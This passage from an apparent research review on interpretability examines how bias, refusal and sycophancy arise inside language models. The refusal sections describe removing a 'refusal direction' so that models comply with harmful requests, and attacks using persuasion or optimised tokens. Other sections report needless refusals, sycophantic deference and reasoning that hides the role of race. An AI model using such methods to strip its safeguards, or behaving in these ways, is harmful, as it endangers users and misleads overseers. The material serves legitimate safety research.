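The factual instruction gives only half of a double dissociation. The other half requires an intervention that reduces HK− errors without affecting HK+ errors, and the circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku suggests one. The known-answer features were weakly active for Karpathy and strongly active for Michael Jordan. Inhibiting them slightly should restore the tendency to decline when the model is guessing about a familiar name, but have little effect when it can reliably answer the question, even if it happens to answer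 wrongly. Neither study tests this prediction, because Lindsey and colleagues did not sort their prompts by what the model knew, and Simhi and colleagues did not intervene on features.

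## Social bias: how demographic information reaches the answer

A name on a job application can influence a model's decision only through the model's activations. The name has to produce some internal representation of the applicant's race or gender, and that representation has to affect the decision. The first step is often useful, because a model that didn't encode whether "Maria" is more likely to be "she" or "he" would write worse English. Social bias comes from the second step, when group membership affects a decision where it is irrelevant.

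A probe can confirm only the first step. Evidence for the second has to come from interventions, and it is more limited for social bias than for hallucination or refusal. The main studies test one link at a time, and none traces a cue all the way to a decision, whereas Lindsey and colleagues traced a familiar name to an answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### What a biased answer reveals

*BBQ* (2021) introduced the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which contains 58,492 questions based on documented stereotypes. In an example from *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a 72-year-old takes a seat at the back of a concert hall while their grandson asks for one at the front. The model must answer which of them was hearing impaired. It can choose the grandson, the 72-year-old or "not enough information", and only the last is justified.

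If a model chooses the 72-year-old, its answer goes beyond the information it was given, much as a hallucination does, and also fits a stereotype about old people. But a single answer is weak evidence of bias, because the model may have guessed or inferred something from where the two people sat. Swapping their seats would help to separate these explanations, since the answer should change if the model relies on the seats but not if it relies on age.

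The benchmark also has versions that supply the missing information. If the text adds that the grandson wears a hearing aid, the correct answer is the grandson, and a model that still chooses the 72-year-old is following the stereotype instead of the evidence. These versions also catch a model that avoids bias by always choosing "not enough information".

Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026), in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, use the benchmark's score for ambiguous questions:

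bias score = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × stereotyped share of definite answers − 1).

Suppose a model answers 100 ambiguous questions. It correctly says there is not enough information 60 times, chooses the stereotyped person 30 times and the other person 10 times. Its accuracy is 0.6, and 30/40 = 0.75 of its definite answers choose the stereotyped person, so the score is (1 − 0.6) × (2 × 0.75 − 1) = 0.2. If the 40 definite answers split evenly, the score would be 0, although the model would still be wrong 40 times. A low score can therefore come from correctly saying there is not enough information or from guessing at random.

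### From a cue to a representation of the group

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, looked for a representation of race in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They used hospital discharge summaries, only 4.3% of which mentioned the patient's race, and trained a probe to predict race from sparse features. The most predictive feature could distinguish Black from white patients on its own, with an AUROC of 0.63 in the 2B model and 0.72 in the 9B model. It was active on "African American" and on some conditions more common among Black patients. It was also active on mentions of incarceration, gunshot wounds and cocaine, so in this case the stereotype is already part of how the model represents the group.

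They then gave the models short hospital notes and asked whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. Amplifying the feature raised the share of "yes" answers by 51 percentage points in the 2B model and 80 in the 9B model. Amplifying features for white patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. The first feature also responds to gunshot wounds and incarceration, so amplifying it may add the idea of violence as well as race.

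Models seem to represent gender more compactly than race. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) used activation patching to change patients' gender and race in generated case descriptions. Patching a single layer clearly changed gender but had much less effect on race, which responded better to patching several neighbouring layers. The survey by Zhang and colleagues describes a similar pattern, in which gender bias is sometimes concentrated in a few late attention heads and other demographic biases are more spread out.

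A model can also represent race without race affecting its decision. In a preliminary draft, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The two applications in each pair differed only in whether the applicant's name was typical of Black or white Americans. The model approved 27.13% of the applications with typically Black names and 27.27% of those with typically white names. Yet the average difference between the two groups' activations grew through the layers, then nearly disappeared in the last one.

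When they multiplied this difference by 40 and added it to the activations in the middle layers, almost all of the 32 tested approvals for applicants with white-associated names became denials. Steering in either direction had much less effect on initial denials. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model retains a biased signal and suppresses its influence. However, the difference was only about 1% of the size of the activations, so the experiment mainly shows what happens when the signal is far stronger than normal. Adding differences between names from the same racial group changed far fewer decisions, but those differences were also much smaller. The results also varied by model. In Qwen2.5-14B, steering had the most effect on decisions about applicants with Black-associated names, and in Llama-3.1-8B it did not reliably change decisions.

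Another of their experiments changed the prompt instead of the activations. They used a second model to search for instructions that would create a racial gap without explicitly telling Gemma to discriminate by race. The most effective one asked Gemma to consider how well applicants' names and regions matched those of successful past borrowers. With this instruction, Gemma approved 37.6% of applicants with white-associated names and 10.0% of those with Black-associated names. The equal approval rates in the original test therefore depended on the prompt.

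### Race and gender in hiring decisions

Ordinary details can have a similar effect in hiring. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models whether to interview candidates whose CVs were identical except for cues to race or gender, such as names. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. In a simple version of the task, the open models' interview rates for Black and white candidates differed by at most about 2 percentage points.

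They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and the description of its culture from its careers page. With details from Meta, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking these commercial models to reason in writing before answering removed the gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. The largest gap in any setting was 12 points.

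The gaps consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. They were about as large after Karvonen and Marks removed the language about diversity from Meta's description. The models' written reasoning did not reveal the cause. For 63 CVs, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the demographic cue, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) cites similar findings on the BBQ questions, where models' explanations leave out the stereotypes that influence their answers.

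To test whether internal representations of race and gender produced the gaps, Karvonen and Marks computed a difference-in-means direction for each attribute. They rescaled each direction so that a few highly variable numbers in the activations would not dominate it. But they did not set the activations to zero along these directions, which had severely impaired the Gemma 3 models in early trials. They moved them to the midpoint between the two groups:

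v' = v − (v·u − b)u,

where v is the activation, u is the direction, with length 1, and b is the midpoint. If white candidates average 1 along u and Black candidates average 3, then b is 2 and every activation ends up at 2. As with ablation, the direction no longer distinguishes the groups, but its value stays within the normal range.

They applied this edit at every layer and token position in four open models with 12 to 27 billion parameters. It usually reduced the gaps to below 1 point, and always to below 2.5. The directions came from short synthetic scenarios but also worked on real CVs. They worked even when the only cue was membership of an alumni group at a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mainly white university, such as Georgetown. This is the best causal evidence that a model's representation of a group produces biased decisions. It doesn't show which components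 turn the representation into a preference, because the edit covers the whole model.

The edit mostly preserved the models' ordinary abilities. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 points in Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 in Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 in Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 in Gemma-3 12B. In settings without bias, the overall acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 points. According to Karvonen and Marks, earlier edits by Nguyen and Tan removed only about half of the racial bias in two models of 2 to 3 billion parameters and transferred poorly to prompts with a different format.

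### When a model overlooks race

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, reduced bias by making a model more aware of race. They compared Llama 3 models before and after alignment, the later training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harmful output. In explicit prompts, they asked how much the model agreed that "black" is related to a word such as "revolver". In implicit prompts, which did not mention race, they asked it to match "black" and "white" with "revolver" and "wallet".

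In the 70B model, alignment reduced the share of biased answers on the explicit prompts from 49.6% to 8.1%. But on the implicit prompts, the share of answers that linked "black" with something negative rose from 64.1% to 91.4%. An unbiased model should score about 50% on these prompts.

Sun and colleagues suspected that the aligned model read "black" and "white" as colours, so that nothing triggered the safeguards it had learned for race. They tested this in the 8B model by activation patching, copying its activations for the two words into a new prompt that asked whether a masked word referred to race or colour. The average rise in the probability of "color" minus the average rise in the probability of "race" was 0.188 for the aligned model, almost the same as for prompts that were openly about colour. The base model scored −0.022, a very slight lean towards race.

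If this explanation is right, making the racial meaning clearer should reduce the bias. Replacing the activations for "black" and "white" with activations from the phrase "Race: black and white" lowered the biased share in the 8B model from 97.3% to 71.2%. Replacements in the early layers worked best. Fine-tuning the model on 431 examples that treated the words as racial terms reduced the share to about 42%.

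Fine-tuning the early layers also reduced explicit bias, from 61.1% to 11.5%, and biased answers on BBQ questions about race, from 46.5% to 26.4%. The model failed to give a clear answer 3.7% of the time, up from 0.7%. Fine-tuning the late layers or all layers raised this to about 17%, so part of the improvement in those cases may come from the model giving fewer clear answers.

The experiments show that how the model interprets the two words affects its answer, but it remains a hypothesis that safeguards switch on. It is also debatable whether the original answers express racial bias. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could reasonably interpret it as racial. However, the 70B model linked "black" with negative words 93.6% of the time even when the prompt was clearly about colour, and English has many negative idioms that use the colour black.

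The two studies describe different disruptions, which is why one reduces bias by removing race and the other by adding it. In hiring, names and colleges make race clear, and the model's representation of race influences a decision when it shouldn't. In the word-matching task, the model seems to miss a racial meaning that might have made it more careful. The aligned Llama 3 8B does represent race when prompts contain names such as DeShawn and Jake, where its score was −0.345, strongly on the side of race.

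The results with names also fit the direction of the hiring gaps. When names replaced "black" and "white", the aligned 70B model gave answers biased against Black people only 38.5% of the time. Because this is below 50%, the model may have overcorrected once it recognised race, although refusals could also have lowered the figure. This account could be tested by applying both interventions to both tasks in the same model. If it is right, removing the race direction should narrow the hiring gap but do little for ambiguous colour words, and strengthening it should reduce bias in word matching but might widen the hiring gap.

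### Neurons and attention heads

Gamboa and colleagues tried to trace bias to particular neurons. They used pairs of sentences such as "Women are always too sensitive about things" and the same sentence about men. They blanked out the first word and measured how much more probability the model gave to the stereotyped choice than to the other. To estimate a neuron's contribution, they raised its activity in steps from zero to its normal level and added up the effects on this difference. They then set the neurons with the highest totals to zero and tested the models on BBQ questions in English, Chinese, German and Filipino. The table shows the results, with accuracy measured on separate tests of general knowledge.

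| Model | Bias score before | Bias score after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.07 | 53.5% | 43.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.60 | 0.47 | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.39 | 0.29 | 41.0% | 39.5% |

The largest reduction in bias came with the largest loss of ability. A damaged model that guesses evenly gets a bias score near zero, so some of Llama's improvement may come from damage. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) uses a better check by measuring accuracy on the BBQ questions that include the information needed to answer them. It reports that its interventions reduce bias on ambiguous questions about gender, nationality and religion, with little loss of accuracy on the unambiguous ones.

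Most of the neurons found in Llama were in the last two of its 32 layers. Neurons so close to the output may only make "women" a more likely word than "men", and the judgement about women may form earlier. The neurons for disability bias were more often in the early layers, and on average they overlapped by only 14% with those for other types of bias, compared with 39% for social class. A stated disability may therefore reach the answer by a different route, but the neurons' positions are only weak evidence of this.

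Work on attention heads has produced conflicting results. *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads* (2026) removes a small set of directions from the outputs of selected heads. In a pilot, this narrowed the gender gap on WinoBias with limited damage to language modelling. *BiasGym* (2025) gives a model a bias to find the heads that carry it, then ablates them.

In *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, Alam (2026) tested another method on Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and found no benefit. The method uses role-play prompts with questions such as which of two groups is more trustworthy. An answer counts as unfair if the model chooses a group and fair if it declines or hedges. The method then ablates the attention heads that contribute strongly to unfair answers but not to fair ones.

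None of the four sets of heads that Alam selected in this way made the models fairer when ablated. Ablating one set seemed to reduce the share of unfair answers in Llama from 71% to 58%, but 31% of the replies could not be classified, so Alam attributes the drop to broken output. Ablating the heads selected for fair answers consistently made the models decline to answer less often. This suggests that the test could detect real effects, and that the scores may have more to do with refusal than with stereotypes. However, Alam may have missed a real effect by selecting the heads with 60 questions, when the original study used 2,516.

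Alam's study also shows that a correlation can be misleading. In Qwen, the heads' fairness scores had a correlation of −0.95 with scores based only on answer length, so the method seemed to be simply measuring length. Alam then varied the length by asking for short or detailed answers. Among the short answers, length explained only 1% of the variation in the heads' scores. Across all the answers, most of the variation depended on which prompt the model received.

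### Removing sparse features and checking for new bias

Ahsan and Wallace also tested whether removing features for race would reduce bias. They asked Gemma 2 2B to invent patients with a history of cocaine abuse, and 88% of the patients were Black. An instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced this to 64%, and removing the feature for Black patients reduced it to 46%.

The method barely worked on more realistic tasks, such as judging a patient's risk from clinical notes or deciding whether to give pain medication. Even ablating seven to nine features related to race changed the difference between the scores for "yes" and "no" by at most 2.9%. The gap between Black and white patients didn't change in three of the five tests and narrowed slightly in the other two. An instruction to ignore race narrowed the gap in four of the tests but overcorrected in the fifth. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that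 in realistic notes, race may be mixed up with medical information needed for these judgements.

*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) reports that reducing bias in one dimension, such as religion, can also reduce or worsen bias in others. Overlap between bias neurons may explain this. Gamboa and colleagues found that, depending on the model and the pair of dimensions, 11% to 81% of the bias neurons for one dimension were also bias neurons for the other. Their overall bias score for each model could hide an increase in one dimension. Karvonen and Marks edited race and gender together and reduced both gaps, but they did not test whether the edited models treated older or disabled applicants differently.

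## Refusal failure: recognising harm and deciding to refuse

In the word-matching task, an aligned Llama model seemed to miss that "black" and "white" could refer to race, so whatever caution it had learned about race had no effect. A model could similarly comply with a harmful request because nothing in its activations marks the request as harmful, which would be a recognition failure. In a control failure, the model represents the request as harmful and complies anyway. Teaching a model more about harm would do little to fix a control failure, because the model already recognises the harm.

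Needless refusal is the opposite error, and it can arise at either step. A model that refuses to explain how to kill the lights in a room may represent the question as dangerous, or it may represent the question as harmless but still refuse because of the word "kill".

### A single direction for refusal

The claim that refusal depends on one direction comes from Arditi and colleagues. Their difference-in-means method produced a set of candidate directions, and they chose one that stopped refusals when removed, caused them when added, and otherwise changed the model's behaviour as little as possible.

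Arditi and colleagues tested 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. Developers had trained some to refuse by fine-tuning on examples and others by preference optimisation, which rewards preferred replies, so the result doesn't depend on one training method. Removing the refusal direction largely ended refusals of harmful requests, and adding it at a single layer made the models refuse many of 100 harmless requests. The researchers identified refusals by stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", and also had a separate model judge whether the replies were unsafe, so that nonsense would not be counted as compliance.

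The effect depended on the model and its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). On a set of 159 harmful requests, removing the direction made Llama-2 7B comply with 79.9% when it had no system prompt, but only 22.6% with the default one. Qwen 7B complied with 74.8% without a system prompt and 79.2% with the default one. In Llama-2, the system prompt can apparently support refusal without relying on this direction.

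It is also unclear what the direction represents. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all the harmful requests and answered nearly all the harmless ones, so the two sets differed both in harmfulness and in whether the model would refuse. The direction could represent the harmfulness of the request, the coming refusal, or some mixture of the two.

### Separating harmfulness from refusal

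In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. They tested three chat models, Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B, and read the activations at two positions, the last token of the user's instruction and the last of the fixed template tokens that separate the instruction from the reply.

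At each position, they averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it accepted. They then gave every misjudged request a score:

score = similarity to the refused harmful average − similarity to the accepted harmless average,

where similarity is the cosine between two activations. A request with similarities of 0.7 and 0.5 would score 0.2, which puts it closer to the refused harmful requests.

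At the end of the instruction, harmful requests mostly had positive scores even when the model later accepted them, and harmless requests mostly had negative scores even when it later refused them. At the last template token, the pattern reversed, and the scores matched whether the model was about to accept or refuse. In Llama 2, this reversal appeared only in the later layers.

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2, the two had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Adding the harmfulness direction made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in the other two models.

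Both directions can produce refusals, so refusals alone can't show what each direction does. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". The correct answer for a harmless request is "No", which is also how a refusal might begin. For harmless requests in Qwen2, adding the harmfulness direction changed "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left "No" in place. For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed "Certainly" to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. Results were similar in the other two models.

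The harmfulness direction changes both the judgement and the refusal, so this is not a full double dissociation. But Zhao and colleagues' results are roughly what we would expect if refusal normally follows from a judgement of harm, because intervening on the judgement should then affect both, and intervening on the later step should affect only refusal.

The evidence that the harm direction controls a model's judgement of harm is stronger for Qwen than for Llama. In a later replication, reported in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), adding a harm direction changed 33% of the judgements in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. But in a second Llama experiment, which matched the size of the added vector and included a random direction for comparison, the harm direction changed no judgements and pushed the replies slightly towards "safe".

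### Which step fails

Zhao and colleagues also averaged the harmfulness score over all layers and classified a request as harmful if the average was positive. The table shows how often this classification was correct for requests that each model had handled wrongly. The persuasive requests are harmful ones with a justification that had got the model to comply.

| Model | Harmful requests the model accepted | Persuasive harmful requests the model accepted | Harmless requests the model refused |
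|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 93.9% | 41.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama-3 8B | 59.3% | 65.0% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2 7B | 54.6% | 75.0% | 91.6% |

Nearly all the plain harmful requests that Llama 2 accepted still scored as harmful, so most of these cases look like control failures. In Llama 3 and Qwen2, 41% and 45% of these requests scored as harmless, so the models may have failed to recognise the harm in many of them. Persuasion seems to have stopped Llama 2 from recognising the harm more often than not.

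Another type of attack adds a string of optimised tokens to the request. Between 91% and 100% of these requests still scored as harmful in the three models, so the attack seems to weaken refusal without stopping the models from recognising harm. Training can have the same effect. After Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of compliance, the models accepted new harmful requests, but the harmfulness scores of those requests barely changed.

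These percentages are rough estimates of how often each step fails. Zhao and colleagues used a threshold of zero for convenience and note that the best value may be different. A wrong score may also be the detector's mistake, even though the model recognised the request correctly. Some labels are also debatable. The plain harmful requests come from Sorry-Bench, a collection that includes requests for professional advice, and representing one of those as harmless isn't clearly an error.

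A better test would strengthen each direction on harmful requests that Llama 2 accepts. If the model already represents the request as harmful, strengthening the harmfulness direction should do little, while strengthening the refusal direction should make it refuse. If it represents the request as harmless, strengthening the harmfulness direction should be enough to make it refuse.

Differences in refusal between languages may also come from control failures. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examined a multilingual model whose middle layers detect harm similarly in English and several Indian languages. The change in activations that accompanies refusal grows in later layers and is nearly at right angles to the harm direction, with a cosine of at most 0.10. Such a model can recognise harm in every language but refuse more reliably in some than in others. Differences in recognition may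 still contribute, because the harm signal was stronger in English, where a probe was about 7 percentage points more accurate.

It is still unclear whether the control step, deciding to refuse, is specific to refusal. Sun, Lu and colleagues argue that the failures have distinct causes, but the H-Neurons that predict hallucinations also affect compliance with harmful requests.

### What the decision depends on

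A model may draw on much more to judge that something is wrong than to decide to refuse. To test this, Reblitz-Richardson found directions in OLMo-3-7B that distinguish moral content from neutral text. Reblitz-Richardson then took 42 pairs of closely matched requests that led to opposite moral judgements, copied part of the activations from one request in each pair into the other, and measured what share of the effect of copying all the activations this reproduced.

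| Number of moral directions copied | Effect on moral judgement | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% |
| 8 | 59% | 22% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% |

Copying more moral content kept changing the judgement but had no further effect on refusal after three directions. Copying a single harm direction reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal, about as much as any of the wider sets. Refusal in OLMo therefore seems to depend on a narrow harm signal rather than the model's wider moral knowledge. However, Reblitz-Richardson gives only one confidence interval for the contrast between judgement and refusal, and it includes zero. OLMo also refused only about 17% of the most severe requests in one test, so it is not an ideal model for studying refusal.

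In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, copying moral content at layer 12 reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement, while a single harm direction reproduced only 59% of the effect on refusal. Removing the refusal direction also reduced Llama's accuracy on moral judgements from 75% to 60.4%, whereas removing random directions barely changed it. In OLMo, removing the refusal direction changed judgement by only 2 points, so the effect on judgement of intervening on the control step can differ between models.

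The point at which refusal is determined also differs between models. In Llama, replacing harmful content with harmless content in earlier layers reduced refusal, but by layer 16 the replacement had no consistent effect, possibly because refusal was already determined. In GPT-OSS-20B, which generates written reasoning before it replies, the outcome can change much later. When Reblitz-Richardson inserted into that reasoning an argument that a harmless request was harmful, the model refused in all seven cases. For reasoning models like this one, activations at the end of the prompt may not reflect a large part of what determines refusal.

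Chat training appears to build most of the refusal step. In OLMo, the refusal directions before and after this training had a cosine similarity of only 0.155, compared with 0.757 for the moral directions. Similarly, in the case of hallucination, chat training seemed to connect an existing familiarity signal to a new behaviour, declining to answer. But the base model's refusal direction is somewhat related to the later one, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* cites work in which base models already refuse some requests.

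### Several directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, challenged the idea that only one direction controls refusal. They searched for directions with the desired effects on refusal and little effect on replies to harmless requests, using optimisation instead of starting from the average difference between harmful and harmless requests.

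They then looked for whole regions of such directions, which they call cones. A cone contains every direction of the form

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + ... + λₙbₙ,

where the vectors b are at right angles to one another and no λ is negative. With two vectors, 0.6b₁ + 0.8b₂ is in the cone, but b₁ − b₂ is not. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. As the number of dimensions rose, more of the directions in the cone had weak effects, especially in smaller models.

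Directions at right angles may still belong to the same mechanism. Removing one in early layers can weaken another in later layers, because the later layers compute from what remains. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore called two directions independent only if removing either one left the other equally strong in every layer. They found several that nearly met this standard, though each additional direction had a smaller effect on refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several together affected refusal more than removing one, and removing four or more affected it more than removing the original difference-in-means direction. This is good evidence that refusal depends on partly separate mechanisms.

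The search method is a weakness in this evidence. Wollschläger and colleagues used the original refusal direction to generate the replies that the new directions had to reproduce. They acknowledge that optimising every direction for the same replies may limit their ability to find fully distinct mechanisms. Optimisation can also find a direction that forces a behaviour by a route the model does not normally use. To address this second concern, they showed that adding text to a prompt could weaken one of the independent directions, so ordinary input can at least affect that direction.

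*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* both supports and limits this claim. It computed directions for 11 categories, including hate speech, incomplete requests, requests that treat the model as human and harmless requests that look dangerous. In Gemma-2-9B, these directions were only partly aligned, with a cosine similarity between pairs of typically 0.4 to 0.6. Yet adding almost any of them to Gemma, Llama 3 or Qwen made the model refuse most requests, harmful or not. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused. The direction for requests that treat the model as human made it stress that it wasn't human, and the one for incomplete requests produced brief expressions of confusion.

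The sparse features suggest that two directions can differ because they combine shared features in different proportions. Many of the same features were active across categories, while others were specific to a subject or style of refusal. But the shared features are not the whole mechanism, because after a direction computed only from safety refusals was removed, the models still declined about 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete, impossible to answer or beyond their abilities, or that assumed the models were human.

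The evidence therefore supports a weaker version of the original claim, that one direction can control much of a model's refusal behaviour. In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) recovered most of a suppressed refusal signal in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by restoring its value along one direction. But other directions can also influence refusal, and researchers don't yet know how many of them correspond to separate mechanisms.

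### Needless refusal as a test

A proposed repair has to be tested on harmless requests as well as harmful ones, because a model that refuses everything would pass a test of harmful requests alone. The 11 directions fail this test. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, the steered models handled between 47.5% and 53.5% correctly. Before steering, they scored 50% by design, because the set included as many requests they handled wrongly as correctly. Steering changed how often the models refused, but hardly improved their ability to refuse the right requests.

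Some directions make the trade-off less severe. Wollschläger and colleagues tested their optimised directions on XSTest, a benchmark that includes harmless requests with alarming wording. At the same rate of needless refusal, these directions produced more refusals of harmful requests than the difference-in-means direction did.

Models also refuse harmless requests. In Zhao and colleagues' results, 78.5% to 100% of these wrongly refused requests scored as harmless. If the models had mistaken the requests for harmful ones, the requests should have scored as harmful. Most needless refusals in these models therefore look like control failures, perhaps triggered by particular words.

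Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, tested whether needless and correct refusals share a mechanism in Llama-3.1-8B. Their harmless tasks included translating sentences about dangerous subjects and identifying their sentiment. The direction for needless refusal varied from task to task, and its average had a cosine similarity of 0.41 with the direction for correct refusal. The table shows the effects of removing the general refusal direction and of a method that uses a separate direction for each task.

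| | Needless refusals | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 55% | 65% |
| General direction removed | 25% | 20% |
| Task-specific method | 0% | 30% |

Removing the general direction prevented more correct refusals than needless ones. The task-specific method was more selective and eliminated needless refusals, but it also prevented more than half of the correct ones. Neither method would be an acceptable repair. The dataset contained only 48 needless refusals, and Maskey and colleagues ran each evaluation once, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

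Zhao and colleagues found needless refusals near correct refusals in activation space at the last template token, while Maskey and colleagues found them among harmless requests for the same task. These findings could both be right, because Zhao and colleagues compared each request with only two averages, whereas the largest differences in Maskey and colleagues' data were between tasks. A translation request could move slightly towards refusal and still be closest to other translation requests.

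The evidence from probes is inconclusive. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) reports that harmful and needlessly refused requests can be separated at layer 14 of Llama-2-13B-Chat. Maskey and colleagues found that their probe separated the two types of refusal almost perfectly from the first layer, before the model had done much processing. They suspect that the probe detected differences in wording, because the requests came from different datasets.

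They also looked for individual attention heads that cause refusal, by replacing each head's output with its output on a similar request that the model had answered. The most influential heads reversed only 3 of 49 needless refusals, and none of the 15 heads tested reversed any of 10 correct refusals. Refusal probably depends on many components working together, which would explain why changing the residual stream has a much larger effect than changing any one head.

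## Sycophancy: how a user's opinion changes the answer

To study sycophancy, an experimenter can ask a model the same factual question with and without a user's wrong opinion and compare the model's activations layer by layer. When the opinion changes a correct answer to a wrong one, the correct answer may have formed in the activations and then disappeared, it may have stayed there while a later step overrode it, or it may never have formed. Only the first two fit the common description of a model that knows the correct answer but gives in to the user.

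### The same question with and without an opinion

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Before each question they added a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B", which always named a wrong option. The models chose the user's option 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. These figures include questions that a model couldn't answer on its own, where following the user may be the best available guess.

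Presenting the user as a beginner or an expert made little difference, changing the rate of sycophancy by at most 4.4% in any model, whereas "I believe" produced 13.6% more sycophancy on average than "they believe". *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) reports an extreme case in Gemma-2-2b. Even when the user claimed to know nothing about the topic and to be almost certainly wrong, the model chose the option they named on 71% of 80 questions, compared with 14% when they named none.

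To find out when the opinion takes effect, Wang and colleagues converted each layer's state directly into token scores for the four options. They then rescaled each option's score:

decision score = (option's score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score).

If the four options score 2, 6, 3 and 4, the last one has a decision score of (4 − 2)/(6 − 2) = 0.5.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, neither the correct option nor the user's stood out in the first ten layers. The runs with and without the user's opinion separated between about layers 16 and 19. The correct answer pulled ahead when no opinion was given, but when one was, the user's answer pulled ahead and the correct answer never built up a strong lead at any layer. The correct answer therefore seems never to have formed, at least in a way that a direct reading can detect, rather than to have formed and been overridden, as the paper's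 title suggests.

Wang and colleagues describe a second stage a few layers later, in which the model's internal representations diverge more deeply. But they measure this divergence by comparing the token probabilities obtained from each layer's state, which means they are again measuring the emerging output, so the second stage may be the same shift growing larger.

They also patched activations in both directions at the layer where this measure was highest, layer 32 in Llama. Copying the state from the run without the opinion into the run with it reduced sycophancy by 36%, though they don't specify whether this is relative or in percentage points. The reverse swap raised sycophancy to 47%. Layer 32 is Llama's last layer, so almost nothing remains after it except converting the state into token scores. Patching there is close to copying the answer itself, so it can't show where the opinion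 took effect.

Wang and colleagues found that the last-layer states for beginners, intermediate users and experts overlapped, and concluded that expertise matters so little because the model does not encode it. This explanation has a similar weakness, since they compared only the main dimensions of variation in the last layer. Llama could represent expertise in a dimension with less variation or in an earlier layer and not use it.

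### How the opinion arrives before the answer

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, looked for the user's opinion before it shows up in token scores. They studied the same Llama model, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, and kept only science questions that a model answered correctly on its own but wrongly after the user stated an opinion. In one question, the correct option is (D), helium, but the user believes the answer is (B), hydrogen.

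A change of letter from D to B involves both the opinion and the ordinary process of choosing an option. To separate the two, Chen and colleagues used a third prompt that states no opinion but swaps the labels, so that helium becomes (B). The model again changes its answer from D to B, this time correctly. They copied the last token's state from the original run into each of the other two, one layer at a time, and measured

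recovery = (patched difference − changed difference) / (original difference − changed difference),

where each difference is the score of the original letter minus the score of the new one. If the difference is 4 in the original run, −2 after the user's opinion and 1 after patching, the recovery is (1 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.5.

When the labels were swapped, patching Llama had almost no effect before layer 17, where recovery jumped. With an opinion in the prompt, recovery began to rise at about layer 12. Information from the opinion therefore reaches the last token several layers before the model retrieves an answer. That information is not yet in a form that converts into token scores, which explains why Wang and colleagues saw no difference at that depth.

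Patching individual attention heads revealed two groups. Some heads before layer 17 had an effect only when the user stated an opinion. Probes could decode the user's answer from these heads' output, but not the correct answer with much accuracy. Heads from layer 17 onwards had an effect in both comparisons, and they encoded whichever answer the model went on to give. Chen and colleagues infer that the early heads bring the opinion to the last token, where it causes the later heads to retrieve the wrong option.

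On this account, the model selects the wrong information, much as a model answers "banana" when asked for KEY1. "Helium" is still in the prompt, along with whatever the model has computed at that position, but the later heads retrieve "hydrogen" instead.

Ablating a small set of the early heads removed most of Llama's sycophancy and barely affected its accuracy on questions that didn't include a user's opinion. This ablation is much better evidence than patching the last layer, because it acts before the model has chosen an answer and leaves the model's ability to choose intact. In Mistral and Gemma, the opinion is spread across more heads.

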